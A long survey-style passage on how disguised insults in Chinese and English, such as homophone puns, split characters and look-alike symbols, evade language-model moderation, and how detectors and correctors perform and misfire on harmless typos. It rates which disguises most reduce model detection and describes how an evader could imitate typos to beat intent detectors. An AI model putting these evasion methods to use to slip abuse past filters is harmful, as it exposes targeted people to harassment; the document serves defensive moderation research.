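Sometimes the respelling is itself the insult. 女拳 ("women's fists") is a mocking way to write 女权 ("women's rights"), which is also pronounced nǚquán. A spelling corrector that restored the standard form would turn a jibe at feminists into a neutral word. One comment in Ma and colleagues' test uses 男拳 ("men's fists"), the same pun applied to men. The program disguised it as 南犬, and C2TU changed that to 男权 ("men's rights"), removing the mockery.

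### Spelling correctors and prompted models

Ma and colleagues also compared C2TU with systems built for ordinary spelling errors and with language models they simply asked to correct the text. The table gives the F1 for restoring whole sentences. A system gets credit for a disguised sentence only if it restores every disguised character and changes nothing else.

| | ToxiCloakCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|
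| C2TU, 7 billion parameters | 70.0 | 88.5 |
| Simple-CSC, 13 billion parameters | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 20.2 | 32.0 |

Simple-CSC, the training-free corrector, measures the similarity of characters partly by their four-corner codes. DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest, although it has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the model in C2TU. On ToxiCloakCN it treated 83.5% of characters correctly, counting both disguised characters that it changed and others that it left alone. A program that changed nothing would have scored about 97.4%. The test format may explain part of this low score, because a single added or missing character in DeepSeek's answer makes the whole sentence count as a failure.

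A third kind of competitor was SCOPE, a BERT-based corrector that learns to predict pronunciations as well as corrections. Ma and colleagues trained it further on offensive comments that their program had disguised, which improved its results on both datasets. It then got 63.5% of sentences right when detecting disguised characters in COLD, compared with 53.9% for Simple-CSC and 88.4% for C2TU.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons why spelling correction works poorly on disguised insults. Correctors are designed for accidental errors, but people often disguise insults on purpose. Correctors are also trained mostly on standard Chinese, which differs greatly from online abuse. SCOPE's results support the second reason. Its F1 for finding wrong characters was 80.1 on ordinary spelling errors but only 60.3 on disguised offensive comments, even after training on such comments.

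The first reason is harder to support with this experiment. A program chose all the new disguises by sound, and a typist could have produced many of the same substitutions by accident. They were probably difficult because of the words they replaced. Ma and colleagues also suggest that further training teaches a corrector fixed pairs of disguises and insults, which would not help it with new disguises.

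C2TU also had an advantage over the correctors because it started with a list of words that might be disguised. The offensive comments in ToxiCloakCN were chosen because they contain words from a published list of insults, and C2TU searches for words from a cleaned version of that list. For COLD, the program disguised words from a list of search terms, and C2TU received the same list. Part of its lead therefore comes from these lists. On a real platform, it would miss any insult that nobody had added to its list yet. Ma and colleagues expect the list to go out of date sooner than the pronunciations.

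The COLD list also includes changes to neutral words. In one comment, which discusses emotional abuse in relationships and doesn't insult anyone, the program turned 女生 ("girls") into 女省. C2TU restored it as 女性 ("women"), because 省 has a second pronunciation, xǐng, that matches 性.

Another output recorded as an error is arguably correct. One commenter typed 喃蛮, apparently a disguise for 南蛮, an old slur for southerners. The program changed 喃蛮 to 喃满, and C2TU restored the slur. This was scored as a mistake because the expected answer was 喃蛮, as the commenter had typed it.

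Another approach is to teach a model about homophones before training it to classify. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces HED-COLD, a large dataset of homophone substitutions, and a training method that links the spelling, sound and meaning of original and altered text.

### Innocent homophones in the tests

None of these experiments used known homophone typos as the harmless class. In Ma and colleagues' tests, as in those of DISP, a false alarm is any change to text that the attack program had not altered, and nobody labelled the writers' own typos. The harmless half of ToxiCloakCN contains wrong homophones, but a program put them there, and they make up 30% of all characters, a far higher share than real typing errors do.

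PCR-ToxiCN comes closest, because its 250 harmless comments include some accidental typos. Guo and colleagues don't say how many, and the four harmless examples they print all look like wordplay. GPT-4o wrongly flagged six of the 250 comments, a published rate of 2.4%, but its rate on typos alone is unknown. If 25 of the comments contained typos, for example, it could have flagged anywhere from none to 24% of those.

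Ma and colleagues include an appendix on "out-of-domain" performance, which compares C2TU's results with different character graphs. The graph built from ToxiCloakCN's source comments and the one built from COLD share 3,118 of their combined 4,374 characters. Using both on ToxiCloakCN lowered the F1 for restoring whole sentences from 70.0 to 68.4, and a general graph of 20,992 characters gave the same result. This suggests that extra characters in the graph do little harm, but the test text was still ToxiCloakCN's forum arguments, so the appendix doesn't show how C2TU performs on ordinary text either.

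When few comments hide insults, most of C2TU's changes could be wrong. On ToxiCloakCN, it wrongly changed 0.18% of all characters. At that rate, 10,000 comments of 30 characters each would contain 540 wrong changes. If 100 of those comments hid one insult each and C2TU found 69 of them, only about 11% of its changes would be right, assuming one changed character per insult. The rate of wrong changes could be lower in comments on recipes and holiday photos, where an insult seldom fits the context, and higher where people make many typos.

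Typos are a particular risk because C2TU compares the written word only with the insult, not with other words the writer may have meant. For example, a writer from southern China who doesn't distinguish "jin" from "jing" might type "ganjin" when she wants to write 房间很干净 ("the room is clean"). If she accepts the input method's suggestion of 赶紧 ("hurry"), she gets 房间很赶紧, which makes no sense, so a language model might give it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. Replacing 赶紧 with 杠精 ("troll") also produces nonsense, but at the 10⁻¹⁷ assumed in the table, that sentence is ten times as probable. ProbDiff is therefore −2.3, and C2TU wrongly makes this substitution.

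When she spelled 干净 correctly, the context kept C2TU from reading it as an insult, but with her typo it no longer did. Her word became a candidate through the same links that help C2TU recognise disguises based on regional pronunciation. Adding 干净 as a third reading would solve this case, since its probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is far higher than that of either other reading. But C2TU would then need a dictionary of harmless words as well as a list of insults, and would have to correct ordinary spelling errors before deciding whether a word hides an insult.

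## Altered character shapes in Chinese moderation tests

A typist can enter a wrong homophone with one careless key press, but splitting a character, such as 加 ("add") into 力口, takes several deliberate ones. A split character is therefore much better evidence of intent than a wrong homophone. It is still poor evidence of harm, because people also split characters in jokes and complaints.

### Matched versions of the same comment

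SinoGlyphBench, a test set released in September 2026, contains 980 Chinese comments from three older collections. One of these is PCR-ToxiCN, the set of RedNote comments with sound-based disguises. Each comment has one of four labels:

- Hostile comments attack a social group, such as women, migrants or people from a particular region.
- Abusive comments insult, threaten or harass someone without attacking such a group.
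- Benign comments are harmless. This label includes quotations and criticism of offensive language.
- Context-dependent comments are so unclear that different plausible readings would lead to different labels.

People found these labels hard to apply. Two annotators labelled every comment independently, and their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.333, where 1 is perfect agreement). The developers then reviewed the whole set and settled the differences.

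They also marked each comment's label-critical words, which are one to three short passages that contain the minimum evidence for its label. In 哪来的傻杯 ("Where did this idiot come from?"), only 傻杯 is label-critical. It is already a sound-based disguise of an insult, so the "original" version of a comment is not always in standard spelling.

A program then altered the label-critical words, the surrounding text or both. It either split characters into their parts or replaced them with similar-looking symbols from another script. For example, 咐, the second character of 吩咐 ("instruct"), can be split into 口亻寸 or replaced with the Japanese symbols ロイす. The developers compared each altered version with its original under the same model and prompt, so differences in topic or wording between comments can't explain the results.

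People can read the altered characters easily. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without any context and named the original character in 99.13% of their 1,144 answers. They made no mistakes with borrowed symbols, but the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the forms used them. The check did not measure reading speed, and a whole comment written this way may be slower to read.

The developers tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used a balanced subset of 157 comments to compare models and prompts more closely.

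### How the alterations changed the models' decisions

The full results cover 176,916 pairs, each made up of an altered comment and its original. The share of harmful comments (hostile or abusive) that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless comments (the other two labels) that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The 4.2 in the table is calculated from the other figures in its column.

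| Altered part | Accuracy lost, in points | Rise in wrongly flagged harmless comments, in points | Originally correct decisions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-critical words | 4.4 | 5.1 | 77.3% |
| Surrounding text | 2.1 | 4.8 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | about 4.2 | 68.3% |
| All versions | 5.0 | 4.7 | 75.7% |

The models correctly labelled about 50 of every 100 original comments. After the alterations, they got about 12 of those 50 wrong but correctly labelled about 7 comments that they had previously mislabelled. Accuracy therefore fell by 5 points, although the models lost almost a quarter of their previously correct decisions. Models can give different answers even to identical text, so the alterations may not have caused all of these changes.

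Changing the label-critical words reduced accuracy about twice as much as changing the surrounding text. The gap shrank only from 2.0 to 1.8 points when the developers adjusted for the number of altered characters. The position of the changes therefore matters in Chinese, as it does in English. When the program altered both parts, the share of harmful comments that the models missed rose by 12.5 points, probably because they could no longer identify the disguised words from context.

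The next table shows the percentage of originally correct decisions that stayed correct after the characters were altered, in the subset of 157 comments. Some prompts warned the model that the text might contain deliberate disguises.

| Altered part | Split, no warning | Split, warning | Borrowed symbols, no warning | Borrowed symbols, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-critical words | 86.1 | 85.0 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
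| Surrounding text | 87.0 | 87.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Both | 77.8 | 81.2 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 83.6 | 84.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 |

The warning raised the averages by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from comments in which both parts were altered. It did not help when label-critical words were split, which is the change an evader has most reason to make, and it lowered GPT-5.5's figure for that change from 93.8% to 82.9%. The prompt without the warning already included a note that the text might be noisy or mix scripts, and an instruction to recover the intended message. A warning might help more if the usual prompt lacked these. The averages also combine harmful and harmless comments, so they can't show whether the warning reduced wrong flags.

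When the models received the comments as text, borrowed symbols were harder for them than split characters. Ten of the models also received the comments as pictures, and in that format split characters were harder. Without a warning, 80.7% of these models' correct decisions on pictures remained correct with borrowed symbols, and 78.1% with split characters. A picture preserves the resemblance between a character and its substitute, but a tokenizer loses it by turning the symbols into numbers.

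Results differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. With characters split in both parts of the comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 98.1% of its correct decisions and Intern-S1-Pro only 51.9%. With borrowed symbols, the figures were 91.5% and 43.3%. The developers conclude that the models they tested remain brittle, but this applies much more to some than to others.

### Why models flag harmless comments

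Models labelled 89.4% of the benign comments correctly before the alterations and 78.3% afterwards. About half of that drop came from comments that the models now called hostile or abusive. They must have labelled most of the rest "context-dependent", since almost none of their answers were invalid.

Misreading could explain some of the wrong flags. One benign comment includes the words 我不讨厌东北人 ("I don't dislike people from the Northeast"). A model that failed to recover 不 ("not") would read this as hostility towards them.

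But wrong flags rose almost as much when the program didn't alter the label-critical words, the ones that showed a comment was harmless. The odd appearance of the surrounding text may have made the comments look suspicious, or the models may have misread that text.

The models caught fewer of the harmful comments after the characters were altered. If they had treated every odd character as a sign of harm, they should have caught more, so the alterations seem to have made harmful and harmless comments harder to tell apart.

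Restoring the intended characters would not prevent every labelling error. Each model had to transcribe the text as shown, write out the intended message, and then choose a label. In 32.8% of the answers, both transcriptions were close enough to the correct ones but the label was wrong. Many of these errors were probably unrelated to the alterations, because the models had also mislabelled about half of the originals.

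### Evidence of intention without evidence of harm

Writing 口亻寸 for 咐 means entering three characters separately, and hardly anyone types 亻 by itself in an ordinary message. To write ロイす, a person has to switch to a Japanese keyboard or copy the symbols. Several such changes in one comment are even less likely to be accidental.

The harmless comments in SinoGlyphBench show why deliberate alteration is not evidence of harm. A program altered them on purpose, so a detector would be right to call every altered character deliberate but wrong to call any of the comments harmful. The rise in wrong flags shows that current models already make this mistake with some harmless comments. The developers advise against treating an unusual appearance as a sign of harm.

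The test can't measure how often real people use split characters to hide abuse, because the developers chose which comments to alter. A hypothetical platform might receive 1,000 comments with split or borrowed characters, 950 of them written that way deliberately and 200 of them abusive. A rule that labels all 1,000 as abusive would be right only 20% of the time, even though 95% were written that way deliberately.

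The parts of a split character are usually valid characters, unlike a handwritten 错字 (a malformed character), so a search for invalid characters won't find them. A program can instead join neighbouring characters and check whether the result fits the sentence better. It needs this check because many ordinary neighbours also form a character when joined. For example, 女子 ("woman") looks like 好 ("good") split in two, so a detector that ignored context would flag a common word.

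### Jokes, faults and scanned text

Splitting a character can draw attention to its components. *MMBERT* (2025), a paper on Chinese hate speech detection, notes that this often adds an emotional or ideological tone. Its example is 默 ("silence"), which consists of 黑 ("black") and 犬 ("dog"). A writer who splits it may want readers to notice "dog" and not be trying to evade a filter.

Other writers want to get past a filter, but for harmless reasons. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of censorship on Weibo, lists "Martian language", a style of writing that uses rare characters, characters split into parts and look-alike symbols, among the ways people avoid it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) describes people who alter words in online reviews to post negative opinions undetected. These are adversarial edits, but a customer who complains about a meal isn't abusing anyone.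 Humour and evasion can also go together. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Be Appropriate and Funny*, observe that internet users invent altered names to avoid censorship, to express strong feelings or to be funny.

Sometimes a platform's filter causes the strange spelling. The World of Chinese's *Getting Mouthy* (2022) reports that filtering had filled comment sections with the character 口 ("mouth") in place of other words, and that people made jokes out of the results. One comment read "What doesn't mouth me to death only makes me stronger". A detector that treats a stray 口 as part of a split character could flag both the filter's output and the jokes about it.

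Missing fonts can create a similar effect on the screen. Rarer characters need suitable fonts, so Chinese Text Project's *Font test page* lets readers compare pictures of characters with how their browser displays them. If a font lacks a character, many systems show an empty box, which looks like 口. The character's Unicode number stays the same, so a detector that reads the text directly is unaffected, but a moderator or a model looking at a screenshot could be misled. An encoding fault, in which software assigns the wrong characters to the stored data, changes the text itself. It usually garbles a whole passage, whereas an evader has to keep the message readable.

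Errors in scanned text are harder to tell from deliberate edits. Wang and colleagues attribute visual errors in Chinese, such as confusing 太 ("too") with 大 ("big"), to text recognition software, which can also split a character in two. The software's errors depend on the image rather than the meaning, so they should appear in all kinds of words, not mainly in insults.

Checking this would require real scanning errors in Chinese text. These were scarce when Li and colleagues collected their photographs of students' essays, and the team found that most existing collections were in other languages. SinoGlyphBench doesn't provide such errors, since its images show clean black text on white and its developers exclude handwriting, screenshots and low-resolution images.

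### Eight kinds of alteration in CNTP

Yang and colleagues cover a wider range of changes in CNTP, their 2025 test set of altered toxic comments. They started with 2,533 toxic and 2,696 non-toxic comments. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words, and a program altered them in eight ways based on a character's shape, sound or meaning. Four people checked the results and removed those that were too hard to read, leaving 20,087 altered comments.

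The table shows their readability scores, from 1 to 5, and the percentage of toxic comments that two models detected with a Chinese prompt.

| Alteration | Readability | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 85.5 | 90.6 |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 61.8 | 85.9 |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 59.0 | 83.0 |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 50.5 | 79.1 |
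| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 75.8 | 94.0 |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Changed character order | 3.8 | 76.6 | 89.9 |
| Emojis | 3.9 | 73.5 | 90.2 |

Homophones were easier to read than split characters and harder for both models to detect, so evaders have good reason to prefer them. The Weibo users in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* seem to agree, since they rated satire, abbreviations and homophones as the most effective ways around censorship. A detector that relies on altered shapes will have good evidence that the comments it finds were disguised on purpose, but it will miss many of the most effective disguises.

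Traditional characters made GPT-4o-mini more likely to flag a toxic comment. If they have the same effect on harmless comments, people from Taiwan and Hong Kong would have more of their comments wrongly flagged. CNTP doesn't include a test of this because the program altered only toxic comments. The effect also depends on the prompt. With English instructions, GPT-4o-mini detected 86.0% of toxic comments whether they were unaltered or in traditional characters.

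The prompt can affect detection as much as the alteration itself. GPT-4o detected 74.2% of toxic comments with split characters when its instructions were in Chinese, but only 39.9% when they were in English. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for split characters fell from 59.0% to 31.8% when its Chinese instructions included examples of toxic and harmless comments, none of which contained disguised words.

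### Showing models examples of altered text

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve detection with examples that did contain disguises. They either put ten examples of each kind of alteration in the prompt or fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini by training it further on ten examples in total. In an appendix, they tested a prompt that told the model to look for possible toxicity, restore any disguised words and then choose a label.

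The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for split characters. The last column assumes that one comment in 100 is toxic and contains split characters, and that the rest resemble CNTP's non-toxic comments.

| Method | Toxic comments detected | Non-toxic comments flagged | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 59.0% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 4.0% | 18% |
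| Three-step prompt | 97.3% | 3.2% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | 98.1% | 30.6% | 3% |

Fine-tuning made the model flag too many non-toxic comments. It wrongly flagged almost a third of them, and using 20 or 40 examples did not help. If most of the training examples were toxic, the model may have learned to answer "toxic" more often.

Adding examples to the prompt caused many fewer false alarms than fine-tuning did. GPT-4o-mini flagged about 35 more of the 2,696 non-toxic comments than it did without examples, and the share DeepSeek-V3 flagged rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. Yang and colleagues warn that both methods can make models misidentify many normal comments, but their figures support this only for fine-tuning. Still, at the 1% base rate in the last column, GPT-4o-mini's extra false alarms cancelled out the benefit of its better detection.

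The models often labelled comments correctly despite misreading them. In one comment, someone had split 猴 ("monkey") into 犭侯 to insult a person's appearance. GPT-4o-mini read it as 狗 ("dog") and called the comment toxic. Native speakers checked its explanations for split characters and found that it had misunderstood 73% of cases when the prompt included examples and 48% with the three-step prompt. The same misreading could make a harmless joke about a monkey look like an insult.

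The false-positive rates on CNTP might be higher in practice because the program altered only toxic comments. A model could score very well by learning that disguised text is always toxic, so the 4.0% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how it would treat people who split characters in jokes. SinoGlyphBench tests this better because its program also altered harmless comments.

### No comparison with ordinary typing errors

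Neither test set includes ordinary typing errors as a separate class. SinoGlyphBench compares original texts with versions that use split characters and borrowed symbols, and CNTP compares altered toxic comments with unaltered non-toxic ones. Some of the source comments surely contain typos, and Guo and colleagues say the harmless half of PCR-ToxiCN contains some. But nobody labelled these typos, and in SinoGlyphBench they can appear in both the original and the altered version, so the comparison can't measure their effect.

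The missing class matters most for look-alike characters. CNTP's program can replace 池 ("pond") with 也 ("also"), which is the right-hand part of 池 but sounds different. Someone typing in pinyin would rarely make that error, but a scanner or handwriting recogniser could. To test whether a model treats accidental errors and deliberate changes differently, researchers would need harmless comments with recorded typing and recognition errors, and the same comments with deliberate changes to the same words.

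## Designing a detector that keeps genuine messages

Every known sign of a deliberate edit also has an innocent cause, so a platform that deletes every message with a suspicious spelling will delete many harmless ones. Weighing several signs together reduces these mistakes, and working out what the message says before acting on it reduces them much further.

### The signals side by side

| Signal | In English | In Chinese | Innocent explanation |
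|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A symbol far from the intended key ("suic1de") or a full stop between all the letters | A split character (力口 for 加) or a look-alike with a different sound | Slang such as "gr8", jokes, scanned text, handwriting input |
| Placement | The only misspelled word is the insult | The only altered word is the insult or, in an advertisement, 微信 (WeChat) | Most words matter in a short message, and writers overlook typos in informative words |
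| Repetition | One sender or many senders keep respelling the same sensitive word | The same substitution appears in many accounts | Slang, quotation, or not knowing the correct spelling |
| Classifier reaction | Correcting one word changes the label | The same | A slip in that word has the same effect |
| Context | The sentence makes sense only if "stupd" means "stupid" | 这游戏真辣鸡 makes sense only if "spicy chicken" means "rubbish" | A slip in an insult, or a popular form that the writer's friends use |

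Context shows which word the writer meant, but seldom whether the odd spelling was intentional. The other four give some evidence of intent, and how much depends on the language. For instance, a wrong homophone is weak evidence of intent in Chinese because homophones make up about 80% of ordinary spelling errors, according to *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020).

### Combining signals by odds

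A detector can combine signals by updating the odds that an edit was deliberate:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal if deliberate) / P(signal if accidental)

Suppose there is one adversarial edit for every 20 accidental errors, and that adversarial edits fall on the insult 90% of the time and accidental errors 5% of the time. An adversarial edit is then 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely as an accidental error to fall on the insult. A misspelled insult therefore raises the odds of an adversarial edit from 1 to 20 to 18 to 20, a probability of about 47%. If the same sender misspells an insult again, and this is independent evidence, the odds rise to 324 to 20, or about 94%.

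All these numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the idea that evaders choose predictable words. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (Aggarwal and Zesch, 2022), three people imagined trying to get 100 hateful posts past a filter. Each person chose three words to disguise in every post and ranked them by priority. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Disguising one word per post based on these choices harmed classifiers almost as much as choosing words by looking inside a trained model. People can evidently guess which words a filter relies on without testing it, although these three were only imagining an attack.

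The second step in the calculation is riskier because someone who doesn't know how to spell "stupid" will probably misspell it again. If such writers repeat the error half the time, the second misspelling multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and the probability rises from 47% to 62% instead of 94%.

Two signals from the same message can also overlap. Suppose an evader's edit always changes the classifier's label, and a random typo does so 7% of the time. If the detector treated a changed label as a separate signal, it would multiply the odds by about 14 and raise the probability from 47% to 93%. But typos that fall on the insult change the label far more often than other typos do. If half of them do, a changed label only doubles the odds, and the probability is 64%. A developer should therefore use real messages to estimate how often the signals occur together.

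The calculation also leaves out people who respell an insult deliberately but harmlessly, for example by masking it out of politeness. Suppose they are as common as evaders, and both groups alter the insult 90% of the time. The probability of evasion is then 32% after one misspelled insult and only 49% after two. Further repetition hardly helps, because it rules out accidents but doesn't distinguish evaders from people who respell the insult harmlessly.

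### The cost of rejecting flagged messages

Even a detector with low error rates can remove many genuine messages if the platform deletes everything it flags. The next example uses 100,000 invented messages. In the last column, the platform corrects each flagged message and then uses an ordinary classifier to check whether the corrected text is harmful. This classifier finds 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

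| Messages | Number | Share flagged | Deleted if flags decide | Deleted if corrected content decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an adversarial edit | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 855 |
| Harmless, with typos | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless, spelled correctly | 79,000 | 0.1% | 79 | 1 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,029 | 866 |

If the platform deletes every flagged message, only 47% of its deletions are correct. Deleting only the messages whose corrected text is classified as harmful reduces wrongful deletions from 1,079 to 11, but lets 95 more harmful messages through.

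Typos may be more common than the example assumes. David and colleagues cite a finding that over 40% of what people type to language models contains typing or grammatical errors. If 40,000 harmless messages contained typos and 59,000 did not, the detector would flag 3,009 messages, and only 32% of its flags would be correct.

The example counts only errors on flagged messages. A platform also runs its ordinary classifier on the rest, and at the same 1% error rate it would wrongly delete about 979 of the 97,921 unflagged harmless messages under either policy. In total, it would wrongly delete about 990 messages if it judges flagged messages by their content and 2,058 if it deletes every flagged message.

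A false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports how often language models call comments toxic when their reference label is non-toxic. Anthropic's Haiku made this error on 12.1% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word and 50.9% of those with four or more such words. The rates for a single human rater were 5.9% and 10.0%. If the classifier in the example wrongly labelled 12.1% of the flagged harmless messages, the platform would delete 131 of them instead of 11. At 50.9% it would delete 549, still about half as many as if it deleted every flagged message.

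Over-correction can increase both wrong deletions and missed attacks in this example. If the corrector turned one in ten of the 1,079 flagged harmless messages into insults, the classifier would label most of these harmful, and wrong deletions would rise from 11 to about 107. If it also replaced the insult with a harmless word in a fifth of the attacked messages, the platform would catch 684 of them instead of 855. A corrector that produces only one version of each message therefore risks losing much of the benefit.

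### From the original message to a decision

The system should first store the message exactly as the writer sent it and make all changes on a copy, because correction would erase evidence of disguise. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a method that uses such evidence to detect text written by AI. The method converts each text to a standard form, measures the difference between the two versions, and gives that measurement to the classifier. The classifier receives no label for attacks, so it has to learn from the training data what the difference implies. A classifier for harmful messages built this way will learn to treat any altered spelling as a sign of harm if its training data contain altered spellings only in harmful messages.

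The first changes to the copy should be the safest, such as removing invisible characters and converting look-alike letters. Shill and Nandi (2026) tested this on detectors of AI-written text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. Their cleaning procedure restored 97% of the documents exactly after a program had inserted invisible characters.

Look-alike characters were harder to handle. A list of 47 pairs converted 61.8% of the substituted characters, while Unicode's full list converted 98.0%. But the full list didn't restore the detectors' performance, and it made four of the nine detectors raise more false alarms on unaltered human text, while the short list did this to none of them. In Chinese, a common Unicode conversion that Shill and Nandi also used turns ordinary full-width commas into Western ones, so the system shouldn't count every converted character as evidence of an adversarial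 edit.

Next, the system should produce several readings of each doubtful word. For English, these include the word as typed, dictionary words with similar spellings, names and slang. For Chinese, the system can add words that an input method would offer for the same pinyin, including regional variants, and try joining neighbouring characters. The readings must include ordinary words as well as insults, or the system could turn a mistyped "clean" into "troll", as C2TU would.

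People also disagree about which word a writer intended. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* (Flor, Futagi and colleagues, 2015), two annotators corrected each of 3,000 exam essays. Although they could read the whole essay, they gave the same correction for only 82.6% of the misspellings that either of them marked.

The system then weights each reading by multiplying the probability of the corrected sentence by the probability that someone who meant that sentence would type what the writer typed, whether by accident or on purpose. It scales the weights to add up to 1. This extends C2TU's comparison of two sentences to any number of readings. A content classifier estimates how likely each reading is to be harmful, and the weighted average of these estimates is the overall score.

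The next table does this for "idit", with invented numbers. Idit is also a Hebrew first name.

| Reading | Weight in "what a bad idit" | Harm score | Weight in "you are an idit" | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| idiot | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Idit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.24 | | 0.92 |

A corrector would treat the first message as harmless if it kept only the most likely reading, or as abuse if it looked only for insults. The average of 0.24 shows that the message is unclear. The writer of the second message almost certainly meant "idiot", so the platform can act without knowing whether the missing o was accidental.

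The decision should depend on this score, not on a separate alarm for suspicious spelling. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) shows that such alarms can become unreliable when texts are altered to trigger an attack detector while the classifier still labels them correctly. If every alarm led to a deletion or a manual check, anyone could create work for moderators with harmless messages. A platform that wants to penalise evasion as well as remove harmful content needs stronger evidence, such as a series of edits that accidents and harmless habits can't explain.

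Unclear messages should go either to a moderator, who needs to see the original and its main possible readings, or back to the writer. *Design and Evaluation of a Social Media Writing Support Tool* (2019) describes a Facebook tool that proofreads text by people with dyslexia before they post it, using a translation model that turns their style of writing into a more standard one. A moderation system could likewise ask the writer privately, "Did you mean 'edit'?" and publish the version they choose. If someone trying to evade the filter falsely answered yes, the system would publish the harmless word.

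The question should name the doubtful word, because a general request to check the spelling may not help. *Confronting Lexical Choice and Error Distribution in Written French* cites research in which students with dyslexia were less successful at proofreading than other students. Some writers will want to keep a joke or dialect spelling, so the question should let the writer confirm the original spelling. Every question also shows an evader that the system flagged the word, so the platform should limit how often one account can use these questions to test new spellings.

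### An attacker who imitates typos

An evader who knows how the detector works can type "stupd" instead of using symbols, or choose a homophone that the input method lists near the top. Varying the spelling and using several accounts remove the evidence from repetition, and adding typos to harmless words weakens the evidence from placement. In a 20-word message with five misspelled words, a careless typist would misspell the insult 25% of the time, compared with 5% when only one word is misspelled. With the earlier odds of 1 to 20, the probability of a deliberate edit drops from 47% to 15%.

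These tricks work against a detector of intent, but they do less against a system that treats "stupd" as "stupid" no matter who wrote it. To evade that system, a writer has to find spellings that seem more likely to mean something harmless, and these may confuse human readers too. For example, readers who see 肽键 ("peptide bond") have to recognise the pun on 太贱 ("so despicable").

An attacker who imitates typos also gives up some powerful edits. Aggarwal and Zesch found that inserting characters or spaces between letters generally harmed classifiers more than leaving letters out. Kang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared inserted symbols with missing letters in two commercial services. Simple cleaning rules can rejoin separated letters, so missing letters probably work better against a platform that uses such rules.

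Large numbers of typos can also disrupt the classifier. David and colleagues point out that someone could use the ordinary typing errors in their test as an attack, without access to the model. An evader can also avoid misspellings altogether. Aggarwal and Zesch give the example of calling people "Einsteins" to mean they are stupid, which no spelling detector will catch.

### Second-language and dyslexic writers

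The innocent explanations in the table of signals apply to some writers more than others. Flor and colleagues studied essays that people typed in English-language exams without a spell checker. Of the essays by native speakers, 10.7% had no spelling errors, compared with 2.3% of those by non-native speakers. But the severity of the errors, measured by edit distance, depended on how well people wrote, not on whether English was their first language. A rule that treats large edit distances as suspicious would therefore wrongly flag weak writers most often in both groups.

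Which words writers misspell also matters. Five-letter words, such as "idiot", accounted for about 5% of the native speakers' errors and more than 8% of the non-native speakers' errors in one of the exams. For six-letter words, such as "stupid", the shares were about 8% and 12%. If second-language writers' errors fell on an insult 8% of the time instead of 5%, the earlier probability of 47% would be 36% for them, and a detector that used 5% for everyone would overestimate the chance that their errors were deliberate.

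Some genuine spelling errors also look like deliberate disguises. Juffs and Naismith (2025), in *Identifying and analyzing noisy spelling errors in a second language corpus*, found that Arabic speakers at lower levels of English often left out vowels, as in "evry" and "cmfortable", perhaps because Arabic script marks only some vowels. Leaving out vowels is one of the 12 disguises that Aggarwal and Zesch tested. Chinese speakers sometimes added a vowel to break up a group of consonants, as in "samalled" for "smelled".

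Juffs and Naismith's learners could use spell checkers, and 78.7% of their texts counted as error-free. This figure is somewhat too high because it includes texts with fewer than one error per 200 words and ignores errors that form a real word. Still, the contrast with the exam essays suggests that a writer's software can matter as much as their first language. A false-positive rate measured on exam essays may be too high for people who write with a spell checker, and a rate measured on carefully checked text will be too low for people who don't.

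Writers with dyslexia are another large group. *I'm Never Happy with What I Write* (Reynolds and Wu, 2018) cites estimates that dyslexia affects about 10% to 17.5% of English speakers. It also cites research in which 17% of dyslexic writers' English errors were real words, such as "there" for "their", which most spell checkers miss. In *The Enduring Challenge of Literacy Issues in Adulthood*, Italian university students with dyslexia made more misspellings that preserved a word's sound than other students did. ANTHRO, which collects altered words by their sound, would store many such errors as variants.

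Comparing a misspelled insult with the rest of the message won't always protect writers with dyslexia. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* reports that adults with dyslexia made more spelling errors than a control group, but not more grammatical or punctuation errors. A detector built on the assumption that honest, careless writers make all kinds of errors could mistake their misspellings for deliberate edits.

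A detector with a low overall false-positive rate can still flag one group's messages more often than others'. In the example with 100,000 messages, the detector flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose 10% of the harmless messages came from writers with dyslexia, and 60% of those messages contained typos. The detector would then flag 3.0% of these writers' harmless messages and 0.9% of everyone else's. Detectors of AI-written text have shown a much larger gap. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) found that these detectors misclassified non-native writers' essays because the language was less varied, and Shill and Nandi report that the false-positive rates exceeded 60%.

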